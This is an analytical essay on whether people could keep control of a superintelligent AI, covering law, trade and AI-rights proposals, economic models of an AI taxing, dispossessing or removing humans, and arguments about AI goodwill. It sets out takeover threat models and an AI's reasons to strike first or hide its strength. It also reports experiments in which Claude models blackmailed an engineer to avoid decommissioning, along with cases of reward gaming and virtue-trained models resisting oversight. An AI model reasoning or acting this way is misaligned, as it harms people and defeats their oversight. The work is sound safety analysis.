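In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that people could stay free by making the decisions themselves and using a superintelligence only to carry them out, even if it obeyed them perfectly. To show why, he imagines humans who serve ants by faithfully doing what the ants want, as the ants understand it.

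In the first of Conitzer's stories, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. The humans never study the world, so they are helpless when a disease destroys the colonies. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters and are free to pursue it as they see fit. They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the colonies to spear. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

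Stricter rules prevent such surprises but also prevent most of the help. Humans who may only give advice can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection to them. Humans who may act only in ways ants would recognise can lead a sick ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug. In the last story, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. It decides to put some ants on spaceships travelling at nearly the speed of light, although its members disagree about whether ants would like that.

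If ants had humans as servants, they could either give orders they understood and forgo most of what humans could do for them, or give broad orders and leave humans to decide what is good for ants. People would face the same choice with a superintelligent AI that served them. If they chose broad orders, they would be subordinate to the AI because it would decide what is good for them.

Unlike ants, people can ask questions, and they can often judge a result without understanding the method. A patient, for example, can tell whether surgery has restored her sight. Conitzer accepts that people could still usefully take part in decisions if AI went only somewhat beyond the best human experts. But he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond human understanding, and he suggests that quantum physics may already be close to the limit. He finds it more realistic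 that AI could become dangerous by being far ahead in a few respects, such as speed or engineering, in which case today's alignment research could still help. His argument covers only AI that is as far above people as people are above ants, and a superintelligence could greatly exceed the best humans at almost everything without being that far ahead.

### Whether law could bind a superintelligence

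People already live under institutions much stronger than themselves. A modern state could imprison almost any citizen, and a large company can outspend almost any customer, yet courts often rule against both. Perhaps the law could restrain a superintelligence too.

But written rules don't enforce themselves. James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, asked whether people could trust "parchment barriers" to hold back power. Dean Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, used Madison's question to open an OpenAI blog about how free societies should adapt to AI. Madison's solution was to divide power among branches of government that could resist one another. Law also restrains rulers because they need other people to carry out their orders. If a president defies a court, soldiers and officials can refuse to go along.

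A superintelligence might not need anyone's cooperation, because copies of it could do the work of soldiers and officials. A court order would then work only if the system chose to obey or something else could force it to. Some people hope AI systems with property and contract rights would have their own reasons to uphold the law. But if obedience remained the system's choice, people would still live under what Sparrow calls domination.

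Probably only another AI system would be strong enough to force a superintelligence to obey. Mowshowitz describes a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. This resembles Madison's rival branches of government. People would still depend on machines stronger than themselves, but several systems that check one another would be safer than one that nothing can check, provided they didn't collude. Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the present path. His plan also needs a limit on the speed of AI progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

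Laws are more likely to work if they take effect while AI systems still need people. Legislators could, for example, forbid AI systems from commanding troops or running courts. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI has only the power that people give it. But such laws would last only as long as people were willing to go without whatever AI could do better.

### The dispute of November 2026

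The leaders of the main AI companies argued about this in November 2026. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Supporters of this view argue that once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. By the same reasoning, they say, if AI could cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control might be irrational or even unethical.

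Executives at other companies had been criticising the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro reports. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had urged a Harvard audience to reject what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Elon Musk still expects superintelligence to make people "like pet Labradors".

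Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He too called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. He took a mixed view of letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He said some uses may have to slow down or stop, including AI that builds the next generation of AI with too little supervision. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it.

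Mills had reported a willingness to hand over some decisions, but Amodei denied a stronger claim, that he wanted to hand over government or free will. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse. The Straits Times noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for a handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic.

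Amodei's remarks are compatible with each other if people can hand tasks to AI and keep control of government. Gradual disempowerment makes that separation hard to maintain. Forecasting tax revenue, diagnosing patients or patrolling streets doesn't amount to governing a country, but a government that had handed over thousands of such tasks might have few real decisions left.

Some people openly defend handing full control to AI. The writer Scott Alexander would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, if people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo (2026) quotes him in *Handing over humanity* and asks how anyone could ever determine that an AI was fully aligned, and where most of humanity would have consented. Someone building AI at a large company told Teslo that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence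 existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people.

Mowshowitz thinks that the companies know how unwelcome a handover would be but have no better plan. The only alternative he considers less bad is not building superintelligence. He may be dismissing Barak's proposal too quickly, but even that proposal requires AI progress to slow down first.

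## The case for lasting peace through trade and law

Another view is that peace could last even if AI systems had the wrong goals and no goodwill towards people. Rival companies would like each other's money, but they trade and mostly keep their contracts because both profit from doing so and courts punish cheating. Perhaps the same incentives could keep the peace between people and AI systems. That would require AI systems that have goals, can plan and respond to incentives.

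### Why each side would strike first

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, give the most detailed version of this case in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider AI systems that are at least partly misaligned, can anticipate how people will react, and have moderate power, meaning some chance of defeating humanity but also a real chance of losing.

Under present law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. The company may delete it, retrain it or give its computers to another system, and the police and courts will support that decision. The company often has good reason to do these things. For example, a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with an overlap of 80%. The system cannot pursue its own goals outside work either, because the company owns all its time and everything it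 earns.

A misaligned system that understands this has a strong reason to resist, and half-measures would be dangerous for either side. If the system killed one chief executive to avoid deletion, a much larger group of people would come after it. If people disabled it only for a while, it might recover and retaliate. Salib and Goldstein therefore assume that whoever attacks will try to destroy or disempower the other side permanently. They assign these values to the possible outcomes:

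| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If the AI expects an attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful. If it expects peace, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for the humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if both stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

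This result depends only on the order of the numbers. That order rests on the assumptions that the winner takes the loser's resources, that war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, and that striking first is better than waiting to be attacked. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions are possible. If a surprise attack were worth only 2,500, for example, an AI that expected peace would keep the peace, and the danger would come only from each side's fear that the other would attack. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

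Laws against attacking people would not help on their own. An AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose, so the threat of punishment can't deter it.

### Why a right not to be shut down would not be enough

An obvious remedy is to forbid companies to delete AI systems or change their goals without consent. Companies could still make a system work for them all day, but they could not legally treat it in the ways it has most reason to fear. Salib and Goldstein model this by supposing that an obedient AI under demanding owners gets 1,500 while the humans get 3,500. Neither side attacks in this model. The AI now does better by obeying than by attacking, which would get it 1,000, and the humans do better by exploiting the AI than by leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000.

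Oddly, this peace would be in danger if people became more generous and left the AI alone, because the AI could then get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking them.

The right is also fragile. The AI's better treatment comes out of the 5,000 the humans would have gained by attacking an AI that stayed peaceful. The AI must receive more than 1,000 or it will rebel, and the humans must keep more than 3,000 or they will prefer to leave it alone, so the total must be more than 4,000. If a surprise attack were worth only 3,999 to the humans, the two sides would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, but no version of the right could get them out of it.

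The AI might also doubt that the right would last. People give something up whenever they treat the AI better, so they are always tempted to take the right away. The temptation grows if they expect the AI to become stronger, since they may not get another chance to defeat it. Thucydides likewise explained Sparta's war against Athens as a response to Athens' growing power.

### How contracts change the payoffs

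Salib and Goldstein propose that the law let AI systems make ordinary contracts. A laboratory might give a system some computing time to use as it likes, in return for the design of a vaccine. If either side cheated, the other could sue. A peace treaty between humans and AI systems wouldn't solve the problem, because if either side broke it by destroying the other, there would be no court left to hear the case.

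Without courts, even a small trade is a prisoner's dilemma. In one example, each side gets 3 if both keep their word and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Both would cheat, so they don't bother to trade. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation, the cheat gets only 2, and both sides do better by keeping their word.

Each trade earns each side only 3, while a successful attack earns the attacker 5,000 but ends trade for good. Trade can otherwise continue indefinitely, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

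An AI that discounts future trades heavily enough would attack however many lay ahead. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of this calculation and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, which is too optimistic. If *d* is the discount factor from one trade to the next, an endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. This requirement is easier to meet if trade is frequent. It amounts to a yearly discount factor of about 0.80 with one trade a day, and about 0.97 with one a week.

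Trade gives an AI a reason not to attack only if it expects to profit from future trades, since it keeps its past profits either way. Salib and Goldstein also note that cooperation depends on there being no fixed last trade. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would have reason to attack just before it. Each would expect this of the other and try to attack slightly earlier, and so on back to the start. An AI that could foresee when it would stop needing people might therefore attack before then.

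War between humans and AIs remains possible even when trade is worth more than war, because if each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still its best response. Giving AIs legal rights could help by showing publicly that people intend to trade, and each honest deal would add to the trust between the two sides.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. But in all these cases, both sides were humans with broadly similar abilities, and neither could easily replace the other. The evidence therefore gives much more support to the idea that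 trade would keep the peace with moderately powerful AI than with AI far beyond us.

### Which rights AI systems would need

Contracts are useless to an AI if its owner can confiscate what it earns, so Salib and Goldstein would also give AI systems the right to own property. They would add the right to sue for deliberate damage (a tort claim). Without that right, people could threaten to destroy a system unless it agreed to their terms. Salib and Goldstein cite Portugal, where the Inquisition imprisoned rich merchants of Jewish descent and seized their goods. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant, because they couldn't collect debts from someone the Inquisition had imprisoned.

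Corporations already have all three rights without being human, and the proposal doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. The rights would also give AI systems something to lose. A court could fine a system that owned money or ban it from certain kinds of business, so laws against fraud or violence would begin to deter it.

Salib and Goldstein would not extend every human right to AI. A right to improve themselves could quickly make AI systems far stronger than people. A right to copy themselves could let them outnumber people by a huge margin, and a right to privacy could let them do both in secret. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, wants a broader social contract that would protect advanced AI agents from any outside change they had not agreed to. Developers could then no longer correct a misaligned system by retraining it unless it agreed, which is a serious drawback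 if the purpose is human safety.

### What people could still sell

This case depends on people having something to offer. At first they would own nearly all the computers, land and power stations, but they could sell those only once. After that, they would have to sell their work, and a superintelligence might do every job better.

Economists' partial answer is comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by buying from someone who is worse than you at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might hire people to look after its servers, even if its robots could do the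 job better, because any computing it used to control robots couldn't be used to find primes.

Alice hires Betty because Alice is short of time. An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to be short of computer chips or energy. If chips are scarce, it may gain by hiring people, who don't need advanced chips to live. If energy is scarce, people compete with the AI for it, and Salib and Goldstein say the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark."

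They also accept that trade would fail if AI were powerful enough. An AI that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself, or had nothing to gain from their work, would have no reason to respect their contracts. If the first AI systems considered for rights were already that strong, they think humanity would die whether or not it granted the rights.

Rights could even make matters worse. An AI that might lose a war today could earn money for years, spend it on chips or weapons, and attack once it was sure to win. Salib and Goldstein would therefore take rights away from AI systems that increased their own abilities without human oversight, or bought weapons or political influence. Governments could also prepare a way to cripple advanced chip production if an AI attacked, which would hurt the AI more than it hurt people. This threat would make war less attractive even if it had only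 a fair chance of working, but it would not deter an AI that could protect the chip factories or build its own.

### An AI too strong to punish

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) extends the argument to a case where courts and governments can no longer restrain the AI. The AI in this model is superintelligent and gives human welfare no weight. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc, and people own the zinc.

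Thompson starts with an AI that governments can still punish. It will buy zinc rather than steal it if it expects them to punish theft, and they will punish theft if doing so harms them less than letting it go.

In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people will move what they can to territory where another AI takes less. The first AI may therefore do better by taking a smaller share. Countries similarly compete for mobile businesses by keeping taxes low. This protection would disappear if people couldn't move or if the rivals agreed not to compete.

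A single AI might also dominate the world. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler who expects to stay in power has reason to leave his subjects enough to keep working. If the AI takes everything in the first period, it gets *S*. People then have little reason to produce, so it gets only *s* in each later period. If it taxes them instead, it gets *T* every period, which is less than *S* but more than *s*. The AI's discount factor from one period to the next is *d*.

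Taxing forever is worth *T* + *dT* + *d*²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − *d*). Taking everything is worth *S* now plus *s* in every later period, or *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*). The AI does at least as well by taxing if

*T*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives *T* ≥ *S* − *d*(*S* − *s*), which rearranges to

*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is the extra amount the AI would gain today by taking everything. The left-hand side is the drop in what it gets afterward, discounted by one period.

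If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 5, the AI gives up 60 today by taxing instead of taking everything. If it took everything, its takings would then fall by 95, from 100 to 5. It will tax if the discount factor *d* is at least 60/95, or about 0.63. When *d* is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 145. When *d* is 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 105.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it could make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But a long life doesn't guarantee patience, since an AI could have almost any goal, including one that concerns only the near future. An AI may also be impatient because it expects to be replaced. If it has a discount factor of 0.9 but a 40% chance each period of being replaced by a successor with other goals, its effective factor is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. That is below the threshold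 of 0.63, so the AI would take everything. This is a serious weakness in the argument, because companies routinely retire old models. Thompson also warns that some safety researchers' plans to build short-sighted AI could backfire, since an impatient AI has more reason to take everything.

In Thompson's bleakest case, an overwhelmingly strong AI has only one opportunity to take anything from people. They can protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance and wait for them to make it. Trading with people is worth *E* to the AI and ignoring them is worth *I*, but the AI discounts the value of trading by a factor β because it has to wait for delivery. It will therefore trade if β is at least *I*/*E*. If *E* is 50 and *I* is 30, for example, β must be at least 0.6. Thompson adapted this case from the economist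 Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial Africa.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor escape. But people could fare badly even if only some of these conditions held. Under a dominant AI that taxed them, they would live at its discretion and might never regain control of their future. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, but argues that a patient owner would still provide food, healthcare and education if this made them more productive. At this level of power, however, the model gives no reason for the AI to leave people free.

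### Why the AI might prefer the land without the people

Thompson's dominant AI can trade with people, tax them or take everything they have, but it can't remove them and use their land, energy and minerals itself. Thompson assumes it would want to keep people working because of comparative advantage.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, objects that comparative advantage shows two parties can gain from trade if both go on existing, but doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but owners sent many of them to glue factories because the work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. Comparative advantage also didn't protect Native Americans from Europeans, who could gain more by taking their land than by trading with them.

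Suppose a woman's work is worth $20 a day to an AI, but the AI would earn $30 a day by using the land and energy that keep her alive. As long as she lives and owns the land, both can gain from trade. But the AI would gain more by taking the land and letting her starve.

This option changes the result of Thompson's model. For example, suppose the earlier figures hold, but the AI could earn 50 a period from the same resources without people. Taxing people brings in only 40 a period, so no amount of patience makes taxing the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and removing people is worth 500. An impatient AI wouldn't spare people either, because it would take the 100 first and then remove them.

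People would be safer if removing them were expensive, but a patient enough AI could still gain by doing it. Suppose removal has a one-time cost of 200, after subtracting anything the AI seizes. The extra 10 the AI would earn each period is worth 10/(1 − *d*) in total, where *d* is the discount factor that measures its patience. That total is more than 200 if *d* is above 0.95. In this illustration, the AI takes everything if *d* is below 0.63, taxes people if *d* is between 0.63 and 0.95, and removes them if *d* is above 0.95. The AI's long life, which reassures Thompson, would therefore make people less safe if the AI could eventually use their resources better than they do.

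### Whether a superintelligence would spare the sunlight

A superintelligent AI would not necessarily leave Earth alone just because the solar system has so much else to offer, as some people hope. Yudkowsky considers a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with machines to collect its energy. Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so the AI would lose almost no energy by leaving a gap for it. But the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, won't send you $77 just because it is the same tiny share of what he owns. An AI that cared even slightly about people might leave the gap, but one that was completely indifferent would have no reason to.

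People could try to buy the sunlight, but they would have to use it to make something worth more to the AI than anything the AI could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could, and he is probably right about a superintelligence with advanced factories.

Salib and Goldstein disagree with this less than they seem to, because they accept that trade fails when an AI is short of energy. They suggest that a powerful AI might solve the shortage by developing fusion power and then be limited by chips instead. That could protect people for a time, but making and running more chips takes more energy, so an AI whose industry kept growing would probably come to want the energy people use. The protection would last only if the AI's ambitions were limited. Yudkowsky doubts that every superintelligence's ambitions would be, because companies would keep building more ambitious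 ones for profit, and a single one that wanted all the sunlight would be enough to end the protection.

### Bargaining when one side is getting stronger

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that people could strike a useful deal with an AI that wanted to preserve itself but couldn't yet overpower them. They expect the deal to last only until the AI could overpower people. In their view, negotiation works when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each could destroy the other, but the peace becomes unstable if one of them finds a way to win safely.

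Bengio and colleagues think AI is better compared to an invasive species than to a predator that needs its prey, because companies are designing AI to do the work that people do now. A predator has reason not to hunt its prey to extinction, but an invasive species that competes for the same food and space doesn't need the native one. This is the same argument as the horse objection, and it applies only once AI can do without people.

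An example from Salib and Goldstein shows how the balance of power affects a bargain. Suppose a war between humans and an AI would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% from war and people only 8%. A peaceful bargain would still be possible, but it might leave people with little more than 8%. If the AI were certain to win and war destroyed nothing, it could expect to get everything by fighting and would gain nothing by bargaining.

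A shift in the balance of power is itself dangerous. An AI that accepted half the resources today would have reason to demand more once it became stronger. People who foresaw this might attack early, and the AI would have reason to hide its growing strength. Trade eases the problem if it makes both sides richer fast enough, but no contract can stop a much stronger party from demanding new terms.

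### How capable an AI the argument covers

Trade protects people to very different degrees depending on what the AI can do.

| The AI's position | What trade can achieve |
|---|---|
| People can reliably switch it off | Useful deals, but people's safety doesn't depend on them |
| It might defeat people but could also lose | A peace that both sides prefer to war, if they trust each other to keep it |
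| It would win, but people earn more for it than it could earn from their resources without them | A reason for a patient AI to keep people alive, on its own terms |
| It would win and could profitably replace people | No protection |

The argument therefore proves that misalignment alone doesn't make war inevitable. It is strongest for AI around the human level, where each side can still hurt the other and has something to sell. It may also cover the first superintelligent systems, which could surpass people in science and strategy but still depend on them to run mines, factories and power stations. But it gives no reason to expect that dependence to last, and companies are already working to end it with better robots.

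Salib and Goldstein hope to preserve the balance by forbidding AI systems to increase their own power without oversight. That rule would not bind the companies that make the systems. Even if a system honoured every contract and never tried to improve itself, its developer could still release a successor that no longer needed people. A lasting peace through trade would therefore also require limits on what developers may build.

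## The case that a superintelligence would be well disposed, and the evidence from training

A superintelligence that cared about people would spare them even after it stopped profiting from trade with them. The orthogonality thesis allows for such an AI but doesn't establish how likely one is. Some philosophers expect high intelligence to produce goodwill on its own. Others think goodwill could come from training on human language, or from developers who deliberately make AI caring. A few people also think that even slight goodwill might save us, since a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing humanity.

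### Whether intelligence brings moral knowledge

In *I, for One, Welcome Our Robot Overlords* (2025), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that greater intelligence brings moral knowledge. The essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* makes a similar case by comparing morality with evolution. A few clever people are creationists, but an AI that reasons well about everything should work out that evolution is true. Likewise, an AI vastly smarter than John von Neumann should work out that some goals, such as filling the world with paperclips, aren't worth pursuing. Being able to imagine a brilliant machine that never notices this doesn't make such a machine likely.

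The usual reply is that someone can know what is right without wanting to do it. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals but allows a close link between intelligence and moral reasoning. A superintelligence could write the world's best ethics papers and still want only to make paperclips. It could reconsider that goal but would have no reason to give it up, because doing so would mean fewer paperclips.

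People sometimes rethink their deepest goals. Dung answers that we don't rethink basic drives such as the need to eat, and that an AI's final goal might be more like a drive than a considered ambition. Hunger strikers can override even this drive for a cause, although they still feel hungry.

Another argument, which Olle Häggström set out in 2018, is that a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right. It assumes that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that a superintelligence could know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without feeling some motivation to do it (moral internalism). In a 2020 survey, about 65% of the philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

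Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and doesn't predict how a machine will behave. Internalism is therefore compatible with an AI that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone. An internalist would conclude only that the AI never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

This shows that an intelligent AI could be amoral, but not how often one would be. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that moral sensitivity and general intelligence may depend on each other as a mind learns, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, it would be hard to build one without the other. Experience with simpler systems counts against his suggestion, because developers can train a program to excel at almost any goal they can score, however pointless. One program that earned points for hitting targets in a boat-racing game learned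 to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Dung accepts that it remains open whether developers would have the same freedom with a system that could handle a wide range of real-world tasks.

### Whether an AI would adopt its makers' goals

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a different argument that intelligence leads to morality. Nobody could write a complicated goal directly into code. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples or clips 20 nanometres long count, and whether something is still a paperclip when nobody is left to use it. An AI would therefore have to learn its final goal.

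It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal. If an AI tests the goal against some further standard, that standard was its real final goal all along, and if it has no standard, it is switching goals arbitrarily. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, meaning how well the AI's goals and beliefs fit together. People seem to do something similar when they start with a vague wish to be happy and gradually work out what that involves.

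Coherence also has to hold over time, so a coherent agent would cooperate with its future selves. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. Sharon Street, another philosopher, described how such a person would have to live in conflict with their future selves. Her character Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and will cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital.

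Engineers can copy or split a program, so an AI might see no sharp line between its own future self and a separate system that carries on its work. Petersen thinks it would also see no sharp line between itself and the human designers who started that work, so it would look to their intentions when deciding what its goal meant. If they built it to make paperclips, they wanted paperclips that people could use, which requires people to exist. The designers' goals are connected to other people's in the same way, so the AI would end up weighing everyone's goals together, which Petersen thinks is roughly what ethical reasoning is.

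He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30%, because every step of his argument has to hold. He also admits that an AI with a very simple goal, such as making copies of one exactly specified paperclip, might have nothing to learn and could still be deadly.

The weakest step in Petersen's argument seems to be the one from the designers' intentions to the AI's own goals. A grown woman may know exactly what her parents wanted her to become, and that their wishes shaped her, without feeling bound to become it. Petersen also imagines an AI that reasons its way to its goals, but training adjusts a present-day neural network's weights from outside, and the network may already have goals by the time it can reason about them.

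### Whether understanding people is enough

In older stories about AI, a machine often takes an order too literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined one that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, put this plan to GPT-4o, by then an old model. It refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm.

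In 2023, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini based a general argument on this kind of understanding in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A language agent is a program that uses a large language model to do its thinking and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. In one experiment, researchers filled a simulated town with such agents. One agent, Sam Moore, had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading the other residents to vote for him.

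Earlier AI systems learned from numerical rewards, which are easy to get wrong. Researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over instead. You can tell a language agent in English to put the red brick on top of the blue one, and it will not mistake flipping the brick for stacking it. You can also tell it not to harm anyone, and read its stored plans to check.

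Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini applied this to the last four steps of Carlsmith's argument, whose probabilities multiply to about 10%. They gave two illustrations of how far language agents might lower that figure. In the first, they cut by 90% both the probability that safe AI is much harder to build and the probability that power-seeking ends in human disempowerment. They also halved the probability that some systems seek power. The total fell to about 0.05%. In the second, they cut two of these three probabilities by half and the other by a quarter, and the total fell to 1.9%.

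Experiments at Anthropic show that a model can understand its instructions and see a moral objection to its plan, yet go ahead anyway. In one fictional scenario, a Claude model with the goal of serving American interests reads an organisation's emails and learns that an employee who is about to decommission it is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning from such a case, in which the model notes that its plan "could be considered blackmail" but proceeds because it couldn't serve its goal after being decommissioned. Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence because a model can give the right answer when asked what it would do and then act differently.

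People could at least read the blackmail plan, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had predicted. The two also considered whether the language model inside an agent might have goals of its own, but they thought this would matter little because the model wouldn't know that its answers were steering an agent. That assumption is out of date, because companies now train models specifically to act as agents. Companies also reward these models for results, which brings back the problem of badly chosen rewards. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had warned that companies would have reason to invest in reward-based training if it worked better. Their low estimates therefore apply to a safer kind of agent than the one companies went on to build.

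### Whether developers could build care in

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that companies give their models "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Hinton expects any smart AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, so he thinks people should stop trying to dominate it. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He also thinks most of these AI mothers would not want to lose their maternal instincts, because they wouldn't want us to die.

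Developers still need a method for reaching this goal. Evolution produced maternal care over a very long time, because mothers who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. Training has no equally reliable way to penalise an AI that acts like a mother only while developers are watching. Mothers also tend to favour their own children over other people's, so an AI that mothered its users might endanger everyone else.

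Even complete success would leave people subordinate. A baby can get its mother to feed it, but can't overrule her about what is good for it. Parents expect to give up authority as the child grows, but people would never catch up with a superintelligence. Sparrow's warning about permanently fixed motives would also apply if, as Hinton expects, the AI protected its instinct from change.

It isn't obvious what kind of good character would be safest. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained several open models of different sizes on three sets of written principles. One set described an Aristotelian virtuous agent that pursues excellence with honesty and justice and has a sense of its own dignity. Another described a subordinate agent that accepts human authority and its assigned role. The third gave general principles about being helpful and harmless.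 For each set, a model criticised and rewrote answers to fit the principles, and the researchers trained the models on the results.

They then tested for two kinds of danger. The first was willingness to help people do harm, for example by making weapons or spreading misinformation. The second was attitudes and actions that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, such as seeking resources, avoiding human monitoring and refusing to back down. The virtuous models did especially well on the first test, but they did worse on the second the more training they received. The subordinate models did best on the second test and worst on the first, since an AI that defers to people will also defer to people with bad intentions.

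The result partly reflects how Del Pinal and colleagues defined virtue. Their principles called for autonomy and self-worth, so the models' objections to arbitrary control are not surprising. Principles that put more weight on humility might produce a different result. But the conflict is real, because an AI with good values has some reason to resist people who want to change them, and so does an AI with bad values that it believes to be good. Anthropic tries to combine the two kinds of character in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. It wants Claude to be wise and virtuous, but also to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight when its aims conflict.

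### Whether a little care would be enough

Nate Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy all life that began on Earth. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether an AI would be that indifferent. People care a little about the other creatures they deal with, even powerless ones. Someone who only liked how cows look could replace them with more attractive cow-shaped objects, but many people care slightly about what actual cows want. Christiano thought it quite plausible that an AI would care about people similarly.

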